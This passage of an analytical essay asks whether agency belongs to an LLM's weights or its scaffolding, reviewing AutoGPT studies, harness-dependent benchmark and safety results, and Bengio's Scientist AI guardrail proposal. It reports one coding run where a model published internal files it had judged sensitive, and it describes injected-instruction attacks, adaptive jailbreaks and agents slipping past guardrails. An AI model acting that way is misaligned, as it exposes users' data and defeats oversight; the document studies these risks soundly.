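This view needs qualifying for a model that has only learned to predict text. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* distinguishes a model from the *entities* it simulates, such as a helpful assistant or a character in a story. Saying that large language models can do something then means that somebody has found an entity, based on the model, that can do it. The same weights might continue one prompt as a careful planner and another as someone who gives up at once. The entity is another candidate for what has the ability. It falls between the weights and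 the scaffolded system because it depends on the prompt but not on the code that runs the commands. If AutoGPT's prompt produces a planner, the weights had the potential to produce one, but they were no more disposed to produce a planner than someone who gives up.

### Doubts about calling either one an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros think neither the model nor the extended system is a genuine agent. They set three conditions for agency. *Individuality* means the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* means it has its own norms, which arise from what it needs to continue existing. *Interactional asymmetry* means the system, rather than its environment, is the source of their interactions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism builds its body and membrane, which makes sugar good for it and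 poison bad, and it steers accordingly.

ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people build and maintain it, and the normativity condition because its standards come from a training objective that engineers wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say whether "the system" here is the input being processed, the fixed set of operations or the hardware. They concede that extensions like AutoGPT's help with interactional asymmetry, because a bare model only reacts to a prompt, while a model in a loop changes what it will react to next. But they don't think this is enough without the other two conditions.

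Their argument is about *autonomous* agency, which requires more than choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal. A program that traded shares for a bank and found a new plan whenever someone blocked the old one would fail their first two conditions. It would still be an agent in the weaker sense, which is the one that helps predict what it will do next.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, ask for less. For them an agent is a system that some things are "up to", in the way that it is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must depend on its environment, on its repertoire of possible actions and on its *accessible history*, the things that this particular individual has learned and achieved. They conclude that current language models are not agents yet. But they suggest that a scaffolded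 system might become one if it combined an existing architecture for simulated characters with modules like Coscientist, a system that plans chemistry experiments. AutoGPT's memory is a crude attempt at an accessible history, and it belongs to the scaffold.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another and to things, and that it varies with the observer and the setting. They therefore reject the search for the thing that has agency. They cite a study in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after using it and others did not. They also suspect a motive for calling AI models agents, because companies can shift blame for harm onto the models if the public comes to see them that way.

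That is a good reason to watch who uses the word and why, but we still need to ask what the system is disposed to do. Two people who disagree about whether AutoGPT is an agent can still agree that it will keep searching for reviews until something stops it, and a third person who expects it to stop after one search is wrong.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini also ascribe mental states, but literally. They hold that language agents, systems that repeatedly call a language model in pursuit of a goal, have beliefs and desires. In AutoGPT, the obvious candidates for desires are the user's goals in the prompt, and the obvious candidates for beliefs are the records in memory. Both are in the scaffold, so on this reading the desires belong to the scaffolded system rather than the weights. Replacing the text about headphones with text about holidays, for example,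 would change the supposed desire without changing the weights.

### Training inside the loop

The view that the weights carry the disposition has become more plausible since 2023 because developers now train models inside loops. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, a program adjusts the weights to raise this quantity:

average of log P(next token | earlier tokens)

The text is fixed in advance. A bad prediction does not alter the next passage, so the model gains nothing from choosing outputs for their effects. Reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools raises a different quantity:

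average of R(run), where the model, the harness and the environment together produce the run

In the training procedure Hugging Face describes, the harness runs many copies of the loop in parallel. A *rollout* is one complete run, including everything the model saw and did. A program scores each rollout, for example by checking whether the software the model wrote passes its tests, and adjusts the weights based on the score. Each command changes what the model sees next, so a model that notices a useless search result and searches differently will score better than one that carries on regardless. Training strengthens whatever in the weights produced the better run.

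Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, is an early product of this kind. It used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. OpenAI designed its model to work with on-screen buttons, menus and text, combining GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. AutoGPT instead used a prompt to try to get similar behavior from a model that OpenAI had released for general use.

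Training of this kind doesn't prove that the weights choose actions for their effects, because it could instead produce many thermostat-like habits that happened to work in the training environments. The causal test from *Discovering Agents* could help distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter might tell the model that the search function now returns only results from 2010 and see whether the model turns to another source. The disposition may also fit one harness better than others, since Hugging Face observes that companies design and optimise some models and harnesses together. Barandiaran and Almendros's objection would still apply, because engineers choose the reward just as they chose the earlier training objective.

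### Two swaps

We could compare the contributions of the scaffold and the weights by changing one and keeping the other. If the scaffold makes the system an agent, GPT-4 should stop being one without the loop, and a much weaker model in the same loop should still be an agent, though an incompetent one. If the disposition to act as an agent is in the weights, GPT-4 should keep it without the loop but have little chance to show it, and adding the loop to a model that lacks it should achieve nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros would expect no genuine agent in any of these cases. Timaite and Castelle would presumably expect people's judgments to depend on how the system is presented, so hiding AutoGPT's "thoughts" might change those judgments more than replacing the model would.

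GAIA reports the first swap, although AutoGPT adds web access as well as a loop. One of its questions is which city a collection of Vietnamese specimens ended up in. GPT-4 on its own replied that it could not browse the internet and gave no answer, whereas GPT-4 with web browsing searched and found "Saint Petersburg". Both views predict this difference, so it isn't evidence for either over the other. GPT-4's behaviour with plugins is better evidence. A person chose the plugins, but GPT-4 backtracked and reworded its searches when the results were unsatisfactory, without AutoGPT's fields for plans and criticism. If OpenAI used the same weights in each version, this suggests that much of the adjusting came from GPT-4. Some software still had to feed the plugins' results back to GPT-4, so the weights weren't acting without a loop.

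In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) carried out the second swap by putting four models into an AutoGPT-style loop. They gave them 50 shopping requests in a simulated online shop and 134 household tasks in a text-based game. GPT-4 bought exactly the right item 24 per cent of the time, Claude 14 per cent, GPT-3.5 12 per cent and Vicuna, a weaker open model, 0 per cent. A simple rule that always bought the first search result did so 6 per cent of the time. In the household game, GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5 per cent of tasks, Claude in 8.2 per cent, GPT-3.5 in 7.5 per cent and Vicuna in none.

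Vicuna scored zero in the shop because it could not write its replies in the required format, so the program had no commands to execute. This counts against the idea that a loop is enough to make a language model an agent. The low scores of Claude and GPT-3.5 are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report that both struggled with instructions like "heat the mug", which assume the player knows how to heat one. The models lacked that knowledge, but a system can pursue a goal persistently without knowing how to reach it.

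Another result from the shop is better evidence of where the choice is made. Yang and colleagues added suggestions from a small specialised model to the prompt. GPT-4 followed a suggestion only about 55 per cent of the time, yet its success rate rose from 24 to 30 per cent. The scaffold supplied the suggestions, but something in GPT-4 had to decide whether to follow them. When GPT-3.5 was given random suggestions instead, its success rate fell from 12 to 6 per cent. The sample was only 50 requests, so GPT-4's six-point gain amounts to three purchases.

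The swaps show that AutoGPT needed both parts. They also suggest that the weights did most of the action selection, while the scaffold supplied the goal, the memory and the ability to act. Someone who requires an agent to have a standing goal of its own will therefore call the scaffolded system the agent, but someone who asks which part chooses the actions will point to the weights.

### How near the loop is

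The code for a loop is about equally short for any model, but models differ in how much else somebody has to add. A model that has only been through pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it might continue AutoGPT's prompt with more instructions instead of a command. It would probably need a detailed prompt that tells it to act as a planner and shows it the format. Even with models that could already follow instructions, Yang and colleagues got poor results when they only described the commands, and much better results when they added one to three examples.

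The more the prompt contributes, the less we can learn about the weights from the outcome, and fine-tuning the model to use the loop would change the weights. Adding a bare loop to a pretrained-only model is therefore a small change that will often fail to produce an agent, and producing one would take larger changes.

A developer that trains a model to use tools through reinforcement learning runs it in a loop a great many times during training. Adding the loop again afterwards is a near change in size, cost and who can make it, and the weights need no further training. It is also near in probability, because companies sell such models to be run in loops. If the company in the chat model example trained its model this way, the model stops after one answer on the website because the website's software never prompts it to continue.

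## The same weights measured in different scaffolds

The AutoGPT experiments used few tasks and models that are several generations old. By 2026, researchers were running current models in several scaffolds on hundreds of tasks. Some compared scores, and others compared how often the system did something unsafe.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore each game, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. They score higher by using fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness.

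According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the harnesses differ in what they keep between requests to the model. The Standard harness keeps whatever notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The table gives the scores as percentages.

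| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. The technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

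OpenAI had already offered an explanation for gaps like this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The model scored 13.3 per cent in the official harness and 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

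ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so no model benefits from better memory software from its provider. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9 per cent to Astra without naming a harness.

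However, a shared harness most lowers the score of a model that its developer trained to rely on something the harness discards. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained, and it recommends that evaluators use the same settings. The company has an obvious interest in the higher score, but a customer who wants to know how the product will perform should probably prefer that score too.

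The two harnesses roughly match two of the possible default scaffolds for judging weights, the plainest one and the developer's own. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which is closer to the third, the best scaffold anybody has built. It let Astra run code, and Astra wrote search algorithms, planners and models of the games. ARC Prize interprets the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

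That description fits the other two harnesses as well. Astra's 99.9 per cent shouldn't be divided into 63 points for the weights and 37 for the adapter, because the adapter can't play a game and what it preserved was the model's own reasoning.

### Safety rankings that change

Researchers have also compared how safely the same model behaves in different harnesses. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 simulated office and computing workflows. In each one, the user makes a harmless request, but the material the system has to handle contains an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the system does what the attacker wanted, such as disclosing a secret or making an unauthorised change.

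They tested six models in three harnesses called OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, for a total of 14 combinations, and ran every workflow three times with each. Attacks succeeded in between 12.6 and 80.9 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. The systems completed the harmless task in 75.0 to 97.6 per cent of runs, so the unsafe ones were mostly not failing at their work. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses, with these attack success rates in per cent:

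| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 is the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeed more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. These differences are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it agreed with fixed checks in about 90 per cent of a sample of 360 runs. That is reliable enough to detect differences this large, but not the 0.2-point difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 in Hermes.

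Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSafe*, found a similar dependence with 328 cases and seven harnesses. Their attacks leave something in the system's memory or files that affects a later, harmless request. They scored each combination of model and harness from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stopping attacks earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and 62.3 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. Across different models in Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7.

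### A two-by-two example

An invented example with two models and two scaffolds shows how a reversal like the one between GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 affects the question of which model is safer. Each number is the percentage of runs in which the system acts unsafely.

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 |
| Model B | 20 | 15 |

Model A is safer in scaffold 1 by 10 points, and model B is safer in scaffold 2 by 15. One might hope to get rid of the scaffolds by averaging, which gives 20 per cent for A and 17.5 for B. But a plain average assumes that people use the two scaffolds equally often. Let w be the share of runs that take place in scaffold 1:

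A's overall rate = 10w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 20w

B's overall rate = 20w + 15(1 − w) = 15 + 5w

The two rates are equal when 25w = 15, so w = 0.6. A is safer overall if more than 60 per cent of runs use scaffold 1, and B is safer if fewer do. The value of w depends on which scaffold customers use, so it can change while both sets of weights stay the same. The ranking also depends on whether the models are compared at their worst, where B is safer (20 per cent against 30), or at their best, where A is safer (10 per cent against 15).

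So we can't say which model is safer here without specifying a scaffold or a mixture of scaffolds. The weights still have dispositions. A's weights are disposed to produce unsafe actions in 10 per cent of runs in scaffold 1 and 30 per cent in scaffold 2, and both are facts about A. But the weights have no single rate that can be quoted without naming the scaffold, which is a problem for any rule under which a developer tests a model once and reports the result.

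The results would have supported a claim about the weights if A had been safer in both scaffolds. Suppose B's rates had been 20 and 40. The scaffold would still matter, since both models would be 20 points worse in scaffold 2, but A would be 10 points safer in each. Even if the gap varied, A would be ahead for every choice of w as long as it was safer in every scaffold, and the simplest explanation would be something in A's weights. This conclusion would hold only for scaffolds like those in the test, so it would be stronger if the scaffolds differed a lot and nobody had designed any of them around A.

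Bai and colleagues' results show both this pattern and the reversal. MiniMax M3 has a lower attack success rate than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all three harnesses, and a lower rate than Kimi K2.6.

### Separating safety from incompetence

A low rate of unsafe actions can also mean that the system does very little, since a harness that stops a model from editing files properly will make it look safe. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether office assistants would make a harmful change to a file after a series of harmless requests. GPT-5.3 did so in only 3.8 per cent of cases when it ran in Codex, but it also carried out fewer of the harmless requests in that setup.

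Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, dealt with this by pairing each of 212 risky programming tasks with a "capability twin", a version of the same work without the danger. They ran each task and each twin four times for 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses, or 86,496 trials in all. A risky task counts towards a system's score only if the system passed the twin all four times:

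attack success rate = (eligible tasks with harm in at least one of four runs) / (eligible tasks)

Automatic checks on files, records and servers decided whether harm had occurred. The measure is strict. A system that caused harm in a random 10 per cent of its runs would score about 34 per cent, because 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. These are the rates for three of the models in the four harnesses they shared:

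| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

As with the two invented models, which of Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max causes harm less often depends on the scaffold. Qwen3.8-Max does so less often in Mini-SWE-agent and Pi, and Opus 4.8 less often in Claude Code and OpenCode. Each rate comes from about 180 to 200 eligible tasks, so the five-point difference in OpenCode may be due to chance, but the twelve-point difference in Claude Code probably isn't. Anthropic makes both Opus 4.8 and Claude Code, and may have trained the model to work with the scaffold.

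Opus 4.8's rate is 27 to 37 points lower than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in every harness. This is good evidence that Anthropic changed something in the weights that makes harm less likely across a range of coding harnesses, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally competent, both passing 97.2 per cent of the harmless twins, but attacks succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time against Qwen3.8-Max and 63.6 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Feng and colleagues suggest from this that safety depends strongly on *post-training*, the training a developer does after the model has learned to predict text. This is a reasonable inference, but they compared finished models from different companies and did not vary the training themselves.

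Feng and colleagues also found that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. The weak model Qwen3.5-4B had failure rates between 89.4 and 97.7 per cent in every harness, while GLM-5.3 went from 28.4 per cent in Mini-SWE-agent to 77.0 in Codex. This may be partly because a model that fails nearly every task has little room to vary. GPT-5.5, also a strong model, stayed between 64.1 and 70.4 per cent overall. But the finding is based on the outcomes of individual tasks, which can differ between harnesses even when a model's totals are similar.

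Feng and colleagues chose not to run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex because each program drops the private reasoning of the other company's models when it replays the conversation. The model would therefore lose its reasoning at every step. The same kind of loss lowered the ARC-AGI-3 scores and may partly explain the low score that Zhang and colleagues recorded for GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code.

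### Chemistry requests with and without a scientific harness

Most of these studies compare one harness with another. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (October 2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared a model in a harness with the same model on its own, using five harnesses that scientists had built for chemistry and biology, four GPT models and 50 requests for help in making a chemical more harmful. They submitted each request as written, in two simple rewordings, and through an adaptive attack that kept rewording the request based on the model's replies. For every method except the adaptive attack, they counted a request as successful if at least one of three attempts got a harmful answer.

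GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2 per cent of the requests as written. With the same weights and no attempt to trick the model, the rate was 2 per cent in the harness STELLA, 4 in CACTUS, 20 in ChemToolAgent, 24 in Biomni and 72 in DrugAgent. The rate for the newer GPT-6 Luna stayed between 2 and 4 per cent in all five harnesses, so whether a harness weakens refusals depends on the model.

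The changes were larger under the adaptive attack. It succeeded on 2 per cent of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38 to 60 per cent when the model was in a harness. For GPT-6 Luna, the rate rose from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent. But CACTUS lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 from 56 to 36 per cent.

The baseline for GPT-5.5 looks too low. One of the simple rewordings got harmful answers from the bare model on 26 per cent of requests, and an attacker who can adapt should do at least as well. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive search only once for each system because of its cost. The rates in the harnesses are still higher than 26 per cent, but by much less than the reported 36 to 58 points.

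Greater scientific ability doesn't explain the pattern either. On a set of 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62 per cent alone, 76 in STELLA and 28 in DrugAgent. STELLA, the harness that improved its score most, didn't change its answers to harmful requests, while DrugAgent, which lowered its score most, raised the rate of harmful answers by 70 percentage points.

### Which part of the scaffold did the work

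A harness has many parts, and these experiments mostly change all of them at once. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists eight components, including memory, the functions the model can call, standing instructions, permissions and checks on the output. Testing every combination, with each component switched on or off, would take 2⁸ = 256 versions. At Feng and colleagues' 1,696 trials per version, that is 434,176 trials for a single model. A careful design could use fewer trials, but the parts also depend on one another.

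Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed components. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 54 per cent of requests in the full STELLA harness, 52 per cent without its external tools and 56 per cent without its memory. In Biomni, disabling the tools raised the success rate from 56 to 60 per cent. These changes are tiny compared with the gap between the harnesses and the bare model, whose rate was 2 per cent, so the tools and the memory probably aren't the main cause on their own. The researchers had to leave in STELLA's code interpreter because STELLA can't produce an answer without it. They conclude that they don't yet know which parts are responsible.

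In one case, Feng and colleagues suspect that the cause is Codex's standing instruction to keep going until the task is completely resolved. Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no similar instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 to let anyone download some internal files as part of a software release. The model wrote that this would expose sensitive data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously left no room to ask, and published the release. In another Codex run, the same model decided that the instruction didn't override its judgment about safety, and stopped.

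Given these traces, the instruction is a plausible cause, but a proper test would be to delete it and rerun the tasks. Judging by the totals, its effect, if any, appears to vary greatly between models. Moving from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raised Kimi-K3's rate by 4 points, Qwen3.8-Max's by 4.5 and GLM-5.3's by 48.6.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) isolates the scaffold's effect better than the other studies and provides some evidence that scaffolds matter less than those studies imply. Gringras asked six models questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call, and uses a final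 call to combine the replies.

Most questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually left out the answer options, so in the separate calls the model was answering a different kind of question from the one on the test. In another experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety question could change measured safety by 5 to 20 points, even without an attack. At least some of the 7.3-point loss therefore probably reflects a change in the measurement rather than in the model's behavior.

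The scaffold accounted for 0.5 per cent of the variation in Gringras's results, and the choice of benchmark for 15.1 per cent. These figures come from simple question-and-answer tests with few tools, where a scaffold has less opportunity to do harm than in an office workflow. Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in an average. On the questions about flattery, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, while the average over all the models barely changed.

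### From a rate to a type

None of these numbers measures whether a system is a tool or an agent. A harmful answer to a chemistry question is information for somebody else to act on, so a system that gives one can still be a tool. Following an attacker's hidden instruction isn't a sign of agency either, because a simple program that obeyed every instruction it read would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent without pursuing any goal. And an agent that plans for months towards a harmless goal may never do anything unsafe.

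ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring agency, because a player has to find a goal and choose actions to reach it. But the score measures how well the player does this. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5 per cent in one harness and 98.0 per cent in the other. It was choosing moves in a loop in both, so it would be odd to call it a tool in the first and an agent in the second because of the difference in score.

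If a model's refusals can change this much with the harness, its tendency to pursue goals might change too, so finding that the weights act as a tool in one scaffold is weak evidence that they will in another. A more direct approach would be to run the same weights in several harnesses and apply the causal test from *Discovering Agents* in each. Even then, in a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move, the model might fail to adapt only because it had no record of what its earlier moves were for.

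## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to stay a predictor

Companies trained the models in those harness experiments to carry out tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants to train a component that can predict what agents will do without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI and describes it as non-agentic.

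"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. It defines goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one class twice as much weight as another. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goal-directedness. Under the counterfactual test, its lack of goals matters far more than its lack of affordances.

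### World model and inference machine

The 2025 design has two parts. The *world model* generates theories, which are causal explanations of the observed data written as statements that people can read. Each theory T gets a weight that depends on its length and on how well it fits:

P(T | data) ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

The researchers plan to train the world model with *GFlowNets*, which teach a neural network to produce each theory with a probability proportional to that theory's weight. Ordinary training tends to settle on one good explanation, even when several fit equally well.

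The *inference machine* takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y, averaged over the theories:

P(Y | X) = the sum over all T of P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose two theories about a chemical have equal weight. One predicts that it is harmless to fish, and the other gives it an 80 per cent chance of killing them. Averaging the two predictions gives a 40 per cent chance that it kills fish, whereas a system that used only the first theory would report no danger.

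Nobody can calculate this average over every theory, so a second neural network learns to approximate it, largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to learning Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can practise on any number of games generated from the rules. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

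### Keeping goals out

A system rewarded for the long-run accuracy of its predictions could raise its score by making the world more predictable. The 2025 design avoids this by training on a fixed set of data, so nothing the system does to the world can improve its score. It also keeps no memory between queries, because an agent needs somewhere to store its goals and information about its own situation.

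Each query is also supposed to have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives without reducing its accuracy. Several answers can be equally correct when a question assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is then undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions.

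Training on human text poses another problem, because a model that imitates the text may also copy the goals, lies and mistakes people write down. The design treats a sentence in the data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and treats whether it is true as a separate, unobserved fact that may help explain why they wrote it. The model is therefore meant to explain a threat in a novel rather than imitate it.

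Lastly, the preference for short theories counts against theories with hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable before anyone looks at the data. This argument applies to the theories the world model generates, but much less to the networks that do the calculating, whose weights could in principle contain a planner that appears in none of the theories.

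### LawZero's safety case

On 3 June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit set up to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its staff are building Scientist AI and developing products from it to sell. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and a study in which language models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One disturbance resembled a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell training apart from use.

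*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of the design since 2025. It describes a *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, and an *Explainer*, which proposes statements that might help to answer a question. The Predictor then estimates how likely those statements are. The main requirement, *consequence invariance*, is that training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Engineers may not even choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors in use. They may add what they observe to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

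The safety argument then considers all the imperfect Predictors that training might produce. It calls one dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a safety filter, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The central result is a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

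Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

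They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition depends heavily on it. A network that misjudges one manipulative reply will probably misjudge similar ones for the same reason, so a single blind spot could produce thousands of mistakes without any coordination. The researchers can't compute C or R directly, and they note that experiments could show that R isn't small but couldn't establish on their own that it is. They also specify what converting raw text into labelled evidence must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method. Their case is therefore an argument about a design, and tests of a trained Predictor could still count against it.

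### What "non-agentic" describes

In the 2025 proposal, "Scientist AI" may mean the inference machine alone or the inference machine and the world model together. The 2026 safety case more carefully distinguishes the trained Predictor from the scaffold that calls it and decides what to release, and from the *system* that the two make up. Bengio and colleagues state that the system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not, so "non-agentic" describes the Predictor. The Predictor includes slightly more than a set of weights, because its answers can include an average over many explanations sampled from the Explainer, but much less than a product.

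Suppose someone writes a short program to sell a flat. G is the statement that the flat sells by the end of June, and h is a record of everything that has happened so far. On each pass, the program lists some possible actions, queries the Predictor Q about each, and carries out the best:

action_t = the action a that maximises Q(G | h_t, do(a))

h_{t+1} = h_t + action_t + result_t

On the first pass, the Predictor returns 0.61 for e-mailing earlier viewers, 0.55 for lowering the price and 0.48 for taking new photographs. The program sends the e-mails, and they all bounce. With the bounces in the record, the Predictor returns 0.40 for e-mailing again and 0.52 for lowering the price, so the program lowers the price.

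The trained component hasn't changed. If someone asked how likely the flat was to remain unsold after the e-mails, the Predictor would return 0.39, just as it returned 0.61 for a sale. Its estimates shift when the e-mails bounce, but they would shift in the same way if the program discarded the estimates, so by the causal test the Predictor isn't choosing them for their effects. The scaffolded system is an agent, because it picks actions for their expected effect on a goal and finds another route when one fails. The record h also gives it the memory that the Predictor lacks.

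This is the conversion that Tallinn proposed for Karnofsky's reporting program, with a better predictor. A single line of code makes the choice, and it would still do so if a person entered the numbers by hand. Nearly all the intelligence that makes the choice a good one comes from the Predictor.

This agent can do harm even if its Predictor is honest. If the list of actions included forging a buyer's signature, with a 97 per cent chance of success, the Predictor would report 0.97 and the program would forge the signature. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that asking their system for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward function, because picking the most promising plan resembles maximising a reward.

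They also conceded that a user could do this kind of conversion "intentionally or inadvertently". They wrote that technical solutions alone could not deal with this, and called for laws and treaties.

### The predictor as a guardrail

Their technical answer is to use another instance of the Predictor as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The guardrail could block the forgery and also check the actions of agents built by other companies. The plan in 2025 was to adapt existing language models for this job first and train a Scientist AI from scratch later.

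The proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because otherwise the agent may find a way round it. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on whether a guardrail can guarantee safety when an agent hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require constraints on how the agent is built, and suggest starting with a Scientist AI that has been turned into an agent and fitted with guardrails.

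The guardrail in the 2026 version raises a further problem, because small increases in risk could add up. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more, compared with giving no answer. Suppose α is 0.1, the probability of harm starts at 0.1 per cent, and each release adds 0.09 to the log-odds. The guardrail permits every release. If the additions accumulate, 50 releases add 4.5, and the probability rises to about 8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases could add up in this way. They suggest giving the whole deployment a fixed risk budget, but leave the details to later work.

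### Two safety claims

People who call Scientist AI safe could mean that the Predictor will not pursue goals of its own, or that nobody will build an agent from it. Evidence for one claim can be irrelevant to the other.

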